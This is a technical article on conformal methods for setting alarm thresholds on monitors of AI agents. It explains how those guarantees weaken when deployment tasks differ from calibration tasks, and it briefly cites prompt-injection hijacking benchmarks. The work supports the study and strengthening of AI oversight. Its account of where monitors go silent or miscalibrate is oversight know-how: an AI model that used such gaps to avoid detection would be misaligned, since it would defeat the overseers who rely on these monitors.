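# Conformal guarantees for AI monitors when deployment tasks differ from calibration tasks

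## What a conformal threshold promises about a monitor

An AI monitor is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many monitors watch agents, which are models that do a job over many steps by writing code, calling tools or browsing the web. The score may come from a second model that reads the agent's transcript, or from a probe, a small classifier fitted to the agent's activations. Conformal methods set the threshold so that an error rate stays below a chosen target. They grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. They assume nothing about how the model or the monitor works, but they do assume that the cases used to set the threshold resemble the cases the monitor will meet. That assumption is harder to meet with a general-purpose agent,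 because people keep giving it new kinds of work.

A task is a kind of job, such as reconciling a month of invoices, and a trajectory is one complete attempt at it. The false alarm rate is the share of safe trajectories on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe trajectories on which it doesn't. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

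Suppose an operator has a monitor that scores each step of an agent's work from 0 to 1, where higher scores are more suspicious. The operator picks 20 tasks, collects 25 safe trajectories for each, and keeps all 500 out of the monitor's training data. These labelled trajectories are the calibration set. The operator wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

### One score for a whole trajectory

The monitor scores individual steps, but a single alarm interrupts the whole trajectory, so a longer trajectory has more chances of a false alarm. If each step of a safe trajectory has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for twenty. Real steps are rarely independent. Without that assumption, the probability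 for ten steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the per-step rate alone does not determine how often the monitor will interrupt safe work.

The remedy is to score each trajectory by the highest of its step scores. The monitor alarms at some step exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so a threshold that controls the maximum controls the whole trajectory, however its steps depend on each other. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies the same correction to a monitor for maintenance agents that read engine sensors. The monitor missed a 5% target for false escalations when calibrated on single windows of data, but met it on both sets of test engines when calibrated on whole trajectories.

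When the maximum is used, one odd step early in a run counts as much as a suspicious ending, and the threshold cannot change during the run. Some monitors of robot policies instead use a band, a threshold that changes over time with the average and spread of scores from successful runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses such a band for some of the methods it compares and the plain maximum for its own probe.

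### The rank argument

The number of calibration trajectories is n, and the target rate is α. If these n trajectories and one new safe trajectory are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution, then the new trajectory's score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places in the sorted list of all their scores.

Now set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration score and alarm on anything strictly above it. The new trajectory sets off the alarm only if its score takes one of the top n + 1 − k places in the joint list, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). To keep this at or below α while alarming as readily as possible, the operator chooses

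k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Ties between scores can only make false alarms rarer.

With 500 calibration trajectories and a 5% target, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, which rounds up to 476, so the threshold is the 476th smallest of the 500 scores. If that score is 0.81, the monitor raises an alarm on every trajectory with a step that scores above 0.81. A new safe trajectory triggers an alarm with probability at most 25/501, or 4.99%, and 24 of the calibration trajectories score above the threshold.

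This is called split conformal prediction because the data used to train the scorer is kept separate from the data used to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the full proof, which doesn't depend on the monitor's quality. A monitor that produced random numbers would also get a valid threshold, but it would flag about 5% of both safe and unsafe trajectories.

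### Losses that are not all or nothing

A false alarm on the last step of a run wastes less than one on the first. Suppose that an alarm halts the agent, and that the operator counts as loss the share of a safe trajectory's steps that never ran. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal guarantee to losses of this kind. The loss has to have an upper limit B, and it must never rise as the threshold goes up. The operator then takes the lowest threshold at which

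(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration trajectory i at that threshold. The B stands in for the new trajectory, whose loss nobody has seen yet, and assumes the worst about it.

The proof uses a hypothetical operator who can see all n + 1 losses, including the new trajectory's, at every threshold and picks the lowest threshold at which their average is at most α. Shuffling the trajectories would not change that choice, so by exchangeability the new trajectory's expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The real operator assumes the worst case for the new trajectory's loss and therefore chooses the same threshold or a higher one, where the loss can be no larger.

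When the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as before. The 24 alarms plus 1 for the unseen case make 25/501, or 4.99%, and one more alarm would raise the total to 5.19%. The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with the threshold. A loss that penalised an alarm for coming either too early or too late would violate this condition, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that violate it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

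### One calibration set, one threshold

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both give marginal guarantees, meaning that the error rate is below target on average over both calibration sets and new trajectories. But an operator draws only one calibration set and keeps the threshold it produces. If the trajectories in that set have unusually low suspicion scores, the threshold is too low and the monitor raises too many false alarms every week afterward.

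If trajectories are independent, the true false alarm rate of a conformal threshold varies across calibration sets according to a known Beta distribution. With 500 trajectories and continuous scores, this distribution has a mean of 4.99% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The true rate is above 5% in 47 of 100 calibration sets and above 7% in about 3 of 100.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed the same thing by simulating a cruder method, which picks the threshold at which 5% of the sample raises an alarm. They drew 1,000 datasets from two bell curves and set a threshold on each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

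Their remedy is to move a few places up the sorted list. The true false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if the threshold lies below the point that 95% of all safe trajectories stay under. For the k-th smallest score to lie below that point, at least k of the n calibration scores must lie below it, and each does so with probability 95%. The chance of a bad threshold is therefore at most a binomial tail:

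P(true rate > α) ≤ Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ.

The operator chooses the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ, the accepted chance of a bad draw. This is called the order-statistic bound because statisticians call the k-th smallest value an order statistic. Gao states the same bound using the Beta distribution. At δ = 5%, the threshold in the example is the 484th smallest score instead of the 476th.

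| Rule for 500 independent safe trajectories | Threshold | Calibration trajectories above it | Average true false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 5% in the sample | 475th smallest | 25 | 5.19% | 55% |
| Split conformal, or conformal risk control | 476th smallest | 24 | 4.99% | 47% |
| Order-statistic bound, 95% confidence | 484th smallest | 16 | 3.39% | 3.4% |

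*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) generalises the idea to other losses. Its method computes an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold and chooses the threshold using that bound instead of the sample average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the resulting threshold can fail only if the operator happened to draw a bad calibration set, which has probability at most δ.

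The extra confidence requires more data. The most cautious finite threshold this method offers is the highest calibration score, and even that is too low if all n scores fall below the 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% with 58 scores and first drops below 5% with 59, so a 5% target at 95% confidence needs at least 59 independent safe units. A 10% target at the same confidence needs 29, and a 5% target at 90% confidence needs 45. (The preprint by Tong and colleagues swaps these last two numbers.) The marginal version needs only 19 for a 5% target.

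The order-statistic bound also requires independent trajectories, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Exchangeable trajectories may all share some hidden influence, such as the quirks of the week in which the operator collected them. The rank argument still holds in that case, because the new trajectory shares the influence too. But the bound no longer holds, since 500 trajectories with a common quirk provide little evidence about how safe work scores in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues make this point in their textbook and require independent draws. Twenty-five attempts at one task are hardly independent of each other, so 500 overstates the evidence in the example.

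Under the marginal guarantee, therefore, the procedure works on average, but the one threshold an operator deploys may permanently have a false-alarm rate somewhat above the target. Under the high-probability guarantee, the operator can be 95% confident that this threshold's long-run rate is at most 5%. Short-run counts will still vary. If the true rate is exactly 5%, 1,000 independent safe trajectories will typically produce between 37 and 63 false alarms. Both guarantees apply to the rate over all safe work combined, so one task may set off the alarm far more often than the rest without violating either.

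Published agent monitors use both kinds of bound. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a split conformal threshold on successful runs for a nominal 10% false alarm rate and notes that the bound holds only in expectation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the order-statistic bound and assigns nine tenths of the false alarm budget to α and one tenth to δ, so that the average rate also stays within the total.

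### Safe trajectories set the threshold

The 500 scores come only from safe trajectories because the false alarm rate applies only to safe work. A new safe trajectory therefore has to be exchangeable only with other safe trajectories. The textbook treats this as label-conditional coverage, obtained by splitting the calibration data by label and applying the rank argument within one label.

The false alarm rate therefore stays the same when unsafe trajectories become more or less common, as long as safe trajectories still get the same distribution of scores. For example, one trajectory in ten might be unsafe while the operator is collecting data, but only one in a thousand in deployment. Statisticians call this label shift, which means that the frequency of each label changes but the examples with that label look the same as before.

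The share of alarms that are real depends on how common unsafe trajectories are. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. If one trajectory in ten is unsafe, about 64% of its alarms are real. If one in a thousand is unsafe, fewer than 2% are real. The conformal guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on safe trajectories.

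If safe work scores differently in deployment than in calibration, the exchangeability assumption behind the rank argument fails. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports an example. Its monitors learned what healthy runs look like on one small language model, qwen2.5:7b, and were then tested on another, llama3.1:8b, with the same plan of work. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, for which 0.5 is chance. The transferred monitors reached 0.527. Recalibrating them on healthy runs of the new model raised this to 0.885.

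Controlling misses works the same way with the labels swapped. The operator collects n unsafe trajectories and picks the highest threshold at which the number of calibration misses plus one is at most the target share of n + 1. With 40 unsafe trajectories and a 5% target, only one miss is allowed. Unsafe trajectories are hard to find. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with injected instructions, and ended with 38 test cases containing an unsafe attempt, two fewer than the minimum set in advance. Unsafe examples also tend to come from staged attacks, and real attackers may behave differently from testers.

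Neither guarantee can replace the other. On AgentDojo, one of Gao's probes caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, despite a high AUROC of 0.92.

### Thresholds that never or always alarm

When there are too few calibration trajectories, k is larger than the number of scores. With 18 safe trajectories and a 5% target, for example, k is 19, but there is no 19th score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite. This vacuous threshold satisfies the guarantee because the monitor never alarms, so its false alarm rate is zero.

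Gao had this problem on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser agents. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87, but a 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29 independent safe units for calibration and only 23 were available, so every threshold was infinite. Gao rightly records the result as an abstention instead of a false alarm rate of zero, which would look like a success in a table. The calibration algorithm in *E-valuator* also returns an infinite threshold under the same condition, and Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the monitor then has no power to detect anything.

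Too little data has the opposite effect when the operator controls misses. With ten unsafe trajectories and a 5% target, even a threshold that catches all ten fails the test, because the calculation adds one miss for the unseen case, which gives 1/11, or 9%. The only rule that meets the target is to alarm on everything. When the operator controls false alarms instead, too little data leaves the monitor permanently silent. Operators notice constant alarms within the hour, but silence can last for months and look like a sign that nothing is wrong.

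### A single threshold against a sequential test

A threshold on a trajectory's highest score discards most of the information in the monitor's scores. *E-valuator* uses more of it. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsuccessful trajectory than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio is large enough. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would guarantee that an alarm level of 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for trajectories of any length, without a calibration set. In practice, the ratio comes from fitted classifiers, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the alarm level by applying the order-statistic bound to the highest ratio from each held-out successful trajectory.

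Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the added complexity of *E-valuator* is worthwhile. They compared four monitors that used the same scores and calibration set. Two applied a single threshold to the raw score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by an upper confidence bound. The other two were versions of *E-valuator*, one using Ville's inequality and the other using the calibrated alarm level.

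The first trial used MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, wrote out solutions step by step, and a separate model scored each step for correctness. A wrong final answer counted as unsafe. Over ten runs, the false alarm rates stayed within their limits at every target, except that the version built on Ville's inequality exceeded its limit at the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions, as one would expect if the estimated ratios were inaccurate.

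That version also detected the most wrong solutions at strict targets, partly because it exceeded the limit. The calibrated *E-valuator* and the upper-confidence threshold detected about the same number. The threshold from conformal risk control detected more than the upper-confidence threshold because it is less cautious. Both single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, while the sequential tests raised theirs much later.

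Average delay can be a misleading way to compare the monitors' speed because it includes only the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches hard cases near the end of a solution will have a longer average delay, even if it is no slower on the cases that both monitors catch.

The researchers used two datasets for harmful content. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, and its scorer had been fine-tuned on the dataset's training portion. The Anthropic Red Teaming data consist of longer conversations in which people try to get harmful answers from a model, and the scorer was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. All four monitors stayed within their false alarm limits on both datasets. They caught nearly everything on FineHarm, with the single thresholds slightly ahead. On the red-teaming data, detection never reached 80%, and the calibrated *E-valuator*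 detected the most, though the single thresholds were again faster.

The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of statistics. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the correctness scorer on Mistral's solutions with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation. At a 30% false alarm target, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% for every kind of monitor.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for the sequential test. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, their method caught 78% of unsuccessful trajectories and a single calibrated threshold caught 36%. However, the single threshold produced false alarms on only 12% of successful trajectories, well below the 40% allowed. Ties may explain this. In their tool-using agents, the scorer was a language model that wrote its probability estimate as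 text, and if many trajectories share the same round number, the threshold has to be above all of them. A scorer with finer gradations would avoid this problem. Together, the two papers give fair support for starting with a single threshold when the scores are fine-grained, and for trying the sequential test when they are coarse or when late detection is still useful.

Neither paper addresses new tasks. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution, and Sadhuka and colleagues split each dataset at random. A false alarm rate within its limit under those conditions confirms that the threshold calculation works.

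### What a new task can change

Deployment work can differ from the calibration set in several ways. The mildest is covariate shift, in which the frequency of each kind of input changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose that 19 of the 20 calibration tasks produce false alarms on 3% of their safe trajectories, and that the twentieth, security testing, produces them on 43%. The average is 5%, as intended. If half of the safe work in deployment turns out to be security testing, the overall rate rises to 23%, even though the rate for each task is unchanged.

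Longer trajectories raise the false alarm rate even when no individual step is unusual. If calibration trajectories have ten independent steps each and the threshold gives exactly 5% false alarms per trajectory, the rate rises to 9.75% for trajectories with twenty steps of the same kind and to 18.5% for those with forty. Calibrating on the maximum step score in each trajectory accounts only for the trajectory lengths in the calibration set.

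A new task may also be of a kind missing from the calibration set. If none of the 20 tasks involved a medical database, the 500 scores give no direct information about how safe work on one would score. *ConfGuard*, which deals with monitoring machines, requires the calibration fleet to come from the operating regimes where the monitor will be used. In its simulations, whenever the calibration and deployment fleets came from the same source, the calibrated monitor escalated an average of between 2.1% and 3.4% of a healthy machine's data windows, below the 5% limit.

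A change in what counts as safe is the hardest to handle. Deleting old tables is sabotage when the job is to write a sales report and routine when the job is to clean up a database. The agent's actions and the monitor's scores may be identical in both cases, but the correct label differs. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It can increase both error rates, because the monitor raises false alarms on behaviour that has become legitimate and misses behaviour that has become dangerous.

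If alarms on a new task jump from 5% to 20% of trajectories, the agent may be misbehaving more often, or safe work on that task may score higher. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read and label some of the trajectories.

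## Counting tasks instead of trajectories as calibration data

A threshold's guarantee can extend to a task that nobody has labelled, but only if we assume that the task and the calibration tasks are all drawn at random from the same large population. If an operator has 20 calibration tasks, there is then no reason to expect the 21st task to be stranger than the first 20. The differences among those 20 are therefore evidence of how much the next one may differ, and the operator needs no other information about it.

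### Shuffling at two levels

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, formalized this assumption as hierarchical exchangeability. The joint distribution of the data must stay the same when the tasks are shuffled, each with all its trajectories, and when the trajectories within any one task are shuffled. In their example, a researcher samples classrooms in a city, tests several children in each, and wants to predict the score of a child in a classroom the study never visited.

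The rank argument behind the 476th score also requires that swapping any of the 500 calibration trajectories with the new one leave their joint distribution unchanged. If trajectories from the same task resemble each other, swapping an invoice trajectory with one from an unseen task changes that distribution, and the argument fails.

Pooling trajectories across tasks can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose one task in twenty is noisy, meaning that all its safe trajectories score higher than any safe trajectory on an ordinary task. If the calibration data has 25 trajectories from each of 20 random tasks, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it includes no noisy task. The threshold then lies among the ordinary scores, and every safe trajectory on the next noisy task sets off the alarm. If the 500 trajectories were independent, the chance of missing the noisy tasks would be less than one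 in a hundred billion. Collecting 1,000 trajectories from each of the 20 tasks would leave the chance at 36%.

### Equal weight for every task

Lee and colleagues repair the calculation with a method called hierarchical conformal prediction. With K calibration tasks and a target rate α, the threshold is the smallest t at which

(F₁(t) + … + F_K(t))/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where Fₖ(t) is the share of task k's calibration scores at or below t. Every task counts equally, however many trajectories it has. The sum covers K tasks but the divisor is K + 1, because the new task also gets an equal share, and the method places that share at infinity.

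In the running example, each of the 21 tasks has a weight of 1/21, and each calibration trajectory has 1/25 of that, or 1/525. At least 95% of the weight must be at or below the threshold, and 0.95 × 525 is 498.75, so the threshold is the 499th smallest of the 500 scores. Only one calibration trajectory may score above it, compared with 24 under the pooled rule. The new task accounts for most of the difference, because its weight of 1/21, or 4.76%, uses up nearly all of the 5% allowance.

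The proof follows the one for conformal risk control, but shuffles both the tasks and the trajectories within each task. The new trajectory is equally likely to come from any of the 21 tasks and to be any of the trajectories in its task. If the operator knew all 21 tasks' scores and set the threshold so that 95% of the weight was at or below it, the new trajectory's score would exceed it with probability at most 5%. The new task's scores are unknown, but treating them as infinite can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

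With fewer than 19 tasks, the new task's share alone is larger than 5%, so the threshold is vacuous. Split conformal prediction has the same minimum for trajectories. A 10% target needs nine tasks and a 1% target needs 99.

The same weights also bound the pooled threshold's average false alarm rate on new tasks. The 476th score has 476/525, or 90.7%, of the weight at or below it, so that rate is at most 9.3%, and one can construct populations that reach this limit. Pooling therefore does less harm than the noisy example might suggest, provided that only the average matters and the tasks really do come from one population.

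Lee and colleagues ran simulations comparing their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, with earlier ones by Robin Dunn and colleagues. The target error rate was 20%. With 20 groups of two observations, ten groups for fitting a model and ten for calibrating it, hierarchical conformal prediction had an error rate of 14.5%, and a version with equal weights but no share at infinity had 23.4%. With 100 groups of five observations, the rates were 18.7% and 20.5%. A third method kept one random observation from each group and ran ordinary split conformal prediction on those. It also met the target on average, but its error rate varied more between simulations because it discarded most of the data.

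For a fixed labelling budget, the method works better with many tasks and few trajectories per task. The table shows how the 5% threshold changes when the operator spreads 500 safe trajectories over different numbers of tasks.

| Tasks | Safe trajectories per task | Threshold | Calibration trajectories above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 476th smallest | 24 |
| 100 | 5 | 480th smallest | 20 |
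| 50 | 10 | 485th smallest | 15 |
| 25 | 20 | 494th smallest | 6 |
| 20 | 25 | 499th smallest | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | Infinite | None |

A threshold with only one calibration score above it will usually raise far fewer false alarms than the target allows, so the monitor will miss more unsafe trajectories. Lee and colleagues prove that, if no two scores tie, the false alarm rate falls short of the target by at most 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration tasks. For a 5% target, this puts the rate between 3% and 5% with 100 tasks, but only between 0% and 5% with 20.

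The guarantee also weights every task equally, however often people run it. If one task sets off many false alarms and makes up much of the traffic, as in the earlier security-testing example, the share of safe trajectories that raise an alarm can be far above 5%.

### A limit within each new task

A monitor's false alarm rate can average 5% across tasks and still be 50% on one new task in ten. The team working on that task will probably switch the monitor off. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses two numbers instead of a single average: α, the error rate allowed within a new task, and δ, the share of new tasks that may exceed α.

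Their threshold is a quantile of quantiles. Within each task, the operator sorts the n trajectory scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The operator then sorts the resulting K task scores the same way and takes the one at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. In the running example, with α at 5% and δ at 10%, the first position is 24.7 rounded up to 25, which is the maximum of the task's 25 scores. The second is 18.9 rounded up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 task maxima, and only one calibration task has any trajectories above it.

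Suppose a new task has 25 safe trajectories. Its maximum score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks among the maxima, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 2/21, or 9.5%. If it doesn't, none of the 25 trajectories triggers an alarm.

This guarantee applies to a batch about as large as the calibration batches. It doesn't directly bound a task's long-run alarm rate, since a task with a rate of 6% still raises no alarm in 25 independent trajectories about one time in five. But a task with a long-run rate above 5% raises at least one alarm in 25 such trajectories with probability at least 72%, so these tasks can make up at most 9.5/72, or about 13%, of new tasks, on average over calibration sets.

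The within-task threshold is not necessarily stricter than the average one. In this example, it equals the 499th score if the two highest scores come from different tasks, and is lower if they come from the same task. An operator who chooses the within-task threshold accepts that one task in ten may be very noisy, so the average rate over new tasks may be as high as 9.5%.

When there are few calibration tasks, δ has to be large. Duchi and colleagues tested their methods on dopamine sensors, where they treated each of 15 electrodes as a separate environment and used five of them to fit and calibrate the model. They had to set δ at 33%, because at smaller values the prediction interval covered the entire possible range. On wildlife photographs, where they had 50 camera traps for training and calibration, they could use a δ of 5%.

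A stricter version also protects against an unlucky set of calibration tasks. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply a binomial bound, like the order-statistic bound from the previous section, at two levels, within each task and across tasks. For each calibration task, they find a threshold that very probably keeps the task's long-run error rate within the target. They then choose a final threshold that is cautious enough for most of the tasks. Suppose the operator wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% on at least 90% of new tasks, with 95% confidence in the calibration set. The method splits the 10% of tasks allowed to exceed that rate equally between the two levels, so it needs 59 safe trajectories on each of 59 tasks, or 3,481 in all.

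Lee and colleagues propose a compromise, bounding the average of the squared error rate by α². Squaring penalises tasks with very high rates. Under an ordinary average guarantee, the chance that a new task's rate exceeds ten times the target can be as high as 10%, but under the squared guarantee it is at most 1%. The method estimates the squared rate from pairs of trajectories, because the probability that two independent trajectories from one task both exceed the threshold is the square of that task's rate. However, the new task's share at infinity, which is 1/(n + 1) with n calibration tasks, must fit within α². For a 5% target, α² is 0.25%, so the operator needs at least 399 calibration tasks.

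Any further loss from the squared guarantee depends on the scores. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, some cases were much noisier than others. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction met its 20% error target on average, but the average squared error rate was 0.11, above the limit of 0.04. The squared version had to cut the average error to 10% to comply. When they divided each score by an estimate of the local noise, both versions complied with almost no loss. The equivalent for a monitor is a score with a similar range on every kind of safe work.

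| What the operator wants on new tasks, at a 5% target | Tasks needed | Safe trajectories needed per task | Threshold with 20 tasks of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate within target | 19 | 1 | 499th of 500 scores |
| Average rate within target, with 95% confidence in the calibration set | 59 | 1 | Infinite |
| Rate within target in a batch, for 90% of tasks | 9 | 19 | 19th of 20 task maxima |
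| Long-run rate within target for 90% of tasks, with 95% confidence in the calibration set | 59 | 59 | Infinite |
| Average squared rate within the squared target | 399 | 2 | Infinite |

The second row applies the order-statistic bound to one random trajectory from each task. These trajectories are independent if the tasks are, so the earlier minimum of 59 independent units becomes 59 tasks.

No method in the table gives a guarantee for one particular new task. Duchi and colleagues show that such a guarantee is essentially impossible without further assumptions. The difficulty is that whatever threshold the operator picks, a task could exist whose safe trajectories all score above it.

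### A few labelled trajectories from the new task

Nineteen labeled safe trajectories from the new task are enough to set a separate threshold for it at a 5% target. With only five or ten, the operator has to combine them with evidence from the calibration tasks.

One way is to rescale the scores. Duchi and colleagues draw a random sample of the same size from every task, including the new one, and divide each task's remaining scores by a high quantile of its sample. They compute a threshold for the rescaled scores and multiply it by the same quantile of the new task's sample, so that a noisy calibration task no longer raises the threshold for less noisy ones. With 30 labelled measurements per electrode and 20 labelled photographs per camera, this made the average prediction set smaller and kept the guarantee, though it helped little at the strictest error targets. The running example has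 too few trajectories for this method, because setting aside 20 per task for scaling would leave five, and the per-task quantile needs 19.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, train a second model to guess the threshold. It takes the scores of a few labelled examples from a task and estimates the value that, say, 95% of the task's scores stay below. The guesses carry no guarantee, so the researchers measure on separate calibration tasks how far they fall short, and add one correction to all of them. The correction is the smallest λ at which

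(F₁(q₁ + λ) + … + F_K(q_K + λ))/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where qₖ is the guess for task k. This is hierarchical conformal prediction applied to the difference between each score and its task's predicted threshold. It therefore needs at least 19 calibration tasks for a 5% target, plus enough other tasks to train the predictor, and its guarantee again holds only on average over tasks.

The method of Fisch and colleagues helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had too little data. In one test, the task was to classify images into ten classes that the model had not seen in training, with 16 labelled examples of each. At a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten classes, while their method returned 3.8 on average and included the right one 95% of the time. When the task was to classify the relation between entities in a sentence, their method returned an average of 1.65 out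 of ten. The advantage on images was smaller at a 90% target, for which 16 examples are enough. There, their method returned 2.85 classes on average, compared with 4.22 for ordinary conformal prediction.

Park and colleagues instead use the labelled examples to adapt the scoring model to each task, and they keep the threshold fixed. This is valid because they also adapted the model to each calibration task before computing the threshold. For a monitor, the operator would fine-tune a probe on ten trajectories from the new task, after doing the same for every calibration task.

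Their experiments also tested whether a guarantee that holds on average across tasks is good enough within individual tasks. In one experiment, each task was to tell apart five classes of image, and the aim was an error rate of at most 10% on at least 90% of new tasks. The method by Park and colleagues met this aim, but pooling all the calibration examples did not, and neither did a version of the method by Fisch and colleagues. The results were the same with sentence relations and with survey data on heart attacks. Neither competing method has a guarantee for individual tasks, so these failures are consistent with the theory, but they show that the gap between average and per-task guarantees appears on real data.

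The most recent method, and the easiest to apply to a fixed monitor, counts the new task's labelled trajectories as calibration data. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction has to discard them, because a task with ten trajectories so far is not exchangeable with finished tasks of 25. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) pick a random calibration task that has more trajectories than the new one, assign its trajectory count to the new task, and remove the chosen task from the calibration set. The new task's labelled scores then receive their normal weight, and only its missing trajectories are treated as having infinite scores.

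Suppose the operator has labelled ten safe trajectories from the new task. One calibration task is used only for its size, 25, and its scores are dropped. The other 19 tasks contribute 475 scores and the new task contributes ten, plus 15 missing scores that are set to infinity. Each of these 500 scores has a weight of 1/500. The threshold is the 475th smallest of the 485 known scores, so ten calibration trajectories may now score above it instead of one. Each further safe trajectory on the new task has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, on average over new tasks.

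Mallick and colleagues ran simulations with 20 groups of 21 observations, half of them reserved for fitting a model. When at most 5% of outcomes were allowed to fall outside the interval, hierarchical conformal prediction always returned an infinite interval. Their own method returned finite ones once it had at least 14 observations from the new group. They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in areas of California, drawing 20 areas as references and one as the new area, with a 10% target. With 20 observations from the new area, their method's intervals were about $175,000 wide on average, compared with $531,000 for hierarchical conformal prediction. Their intervals missed 6.2% of incomes, compared with 1.7% for hierarchical conformal prediction, but were still within the target.

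The proof assumes that the size of a task's sample is unrelated to how the task behaves. Operators can easily violate this by collecting more data on tasks that have caused trouble. The labelled trajectories also have to be ordinary ones, such as the first ten safe runs. If reviewers label only trajectories that the monitor flags, the ten safe runs they collect will have unusually high scores and the threshold will be wrong.

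*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a Bayesian alternative that gives each task its own parameters and uses a shared prior to pull them toward each other. This can make better use of a few tasks, but the results depend on how well the prior describes the differences between tasks. With 20 tasks, there is little data to check that.

### Whether new tasks come from the same population

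All these methods depend on exchangeable tasks, a doubtful assumption for AI agents because a general-purpose agent's new tasks follow patterns. Park and colleagues call the assumption reasonable in many settings, since they think new categories arrive in an existing system without any systematic pattern and the assumption need not hold exactly. That may be true of a photo classifier that acquires new kinds of animals.

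Benchmark tasks are a problem because people choose them. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) says that exchangeability can be broken by hand-picked benchmark items, updates to the agent, and adversaries who choose their queries after seeing the calibration set. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that they can grade automatically and run in a sandbox. If a threshold is calibrated on such tasks, its guarantee covers the next task that the same designers might have written, but not a customer's half-finished migration of a payroll system.

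Time is a harder problem, because users often bring new tasks when the model becomes good enough to do them. If tasks were exchangeable, someone who saw 21 of them without dates could pick out the newest only by luck. With agent tasks, this would often be easy, because the newest is likely to be longer and require more permissions. Length alone raises the false alarm rate, as the earlier calculation for forty-step trajectories showed, so operators will probably see more false alarms on new tasks than the guarantee allows.

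The guarantee can also mislead even if the population never changes, because it covers the next task drawn from the whole population, and many such tasks will be familiar. Suppose 90% of tasks are familiar and have a false alarm rate of 1%, while the other 10% are unlike anything in the calibration set and have a rate of 41%. The average is the guaranteed 5%, but an operator who applies that figure to the unfamiliar tasks will underestimate their false alarm rate by a factor of about eight.

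Counting related tasks separately overstates the amount of calibration data. In the image experiment by Park and colleagues, each of the 500 calibration tasks was a random set of five classes drawn from the same 16, so about nine in ten pairs of tasks shared at least one class. The new tasks used 20 other classes, so the evidence about unfamiliar classes came from 16 examples, not 500. Agent benchmarks often have the same structure, with dozens of tasks built on one code repository or one simulated company. If the operator's 20 tasks come from five such families of four tasks each, and new work will come from new families, the relevant count is five. A finite threshold requires at least 19, so the valid threshold here is infinite.

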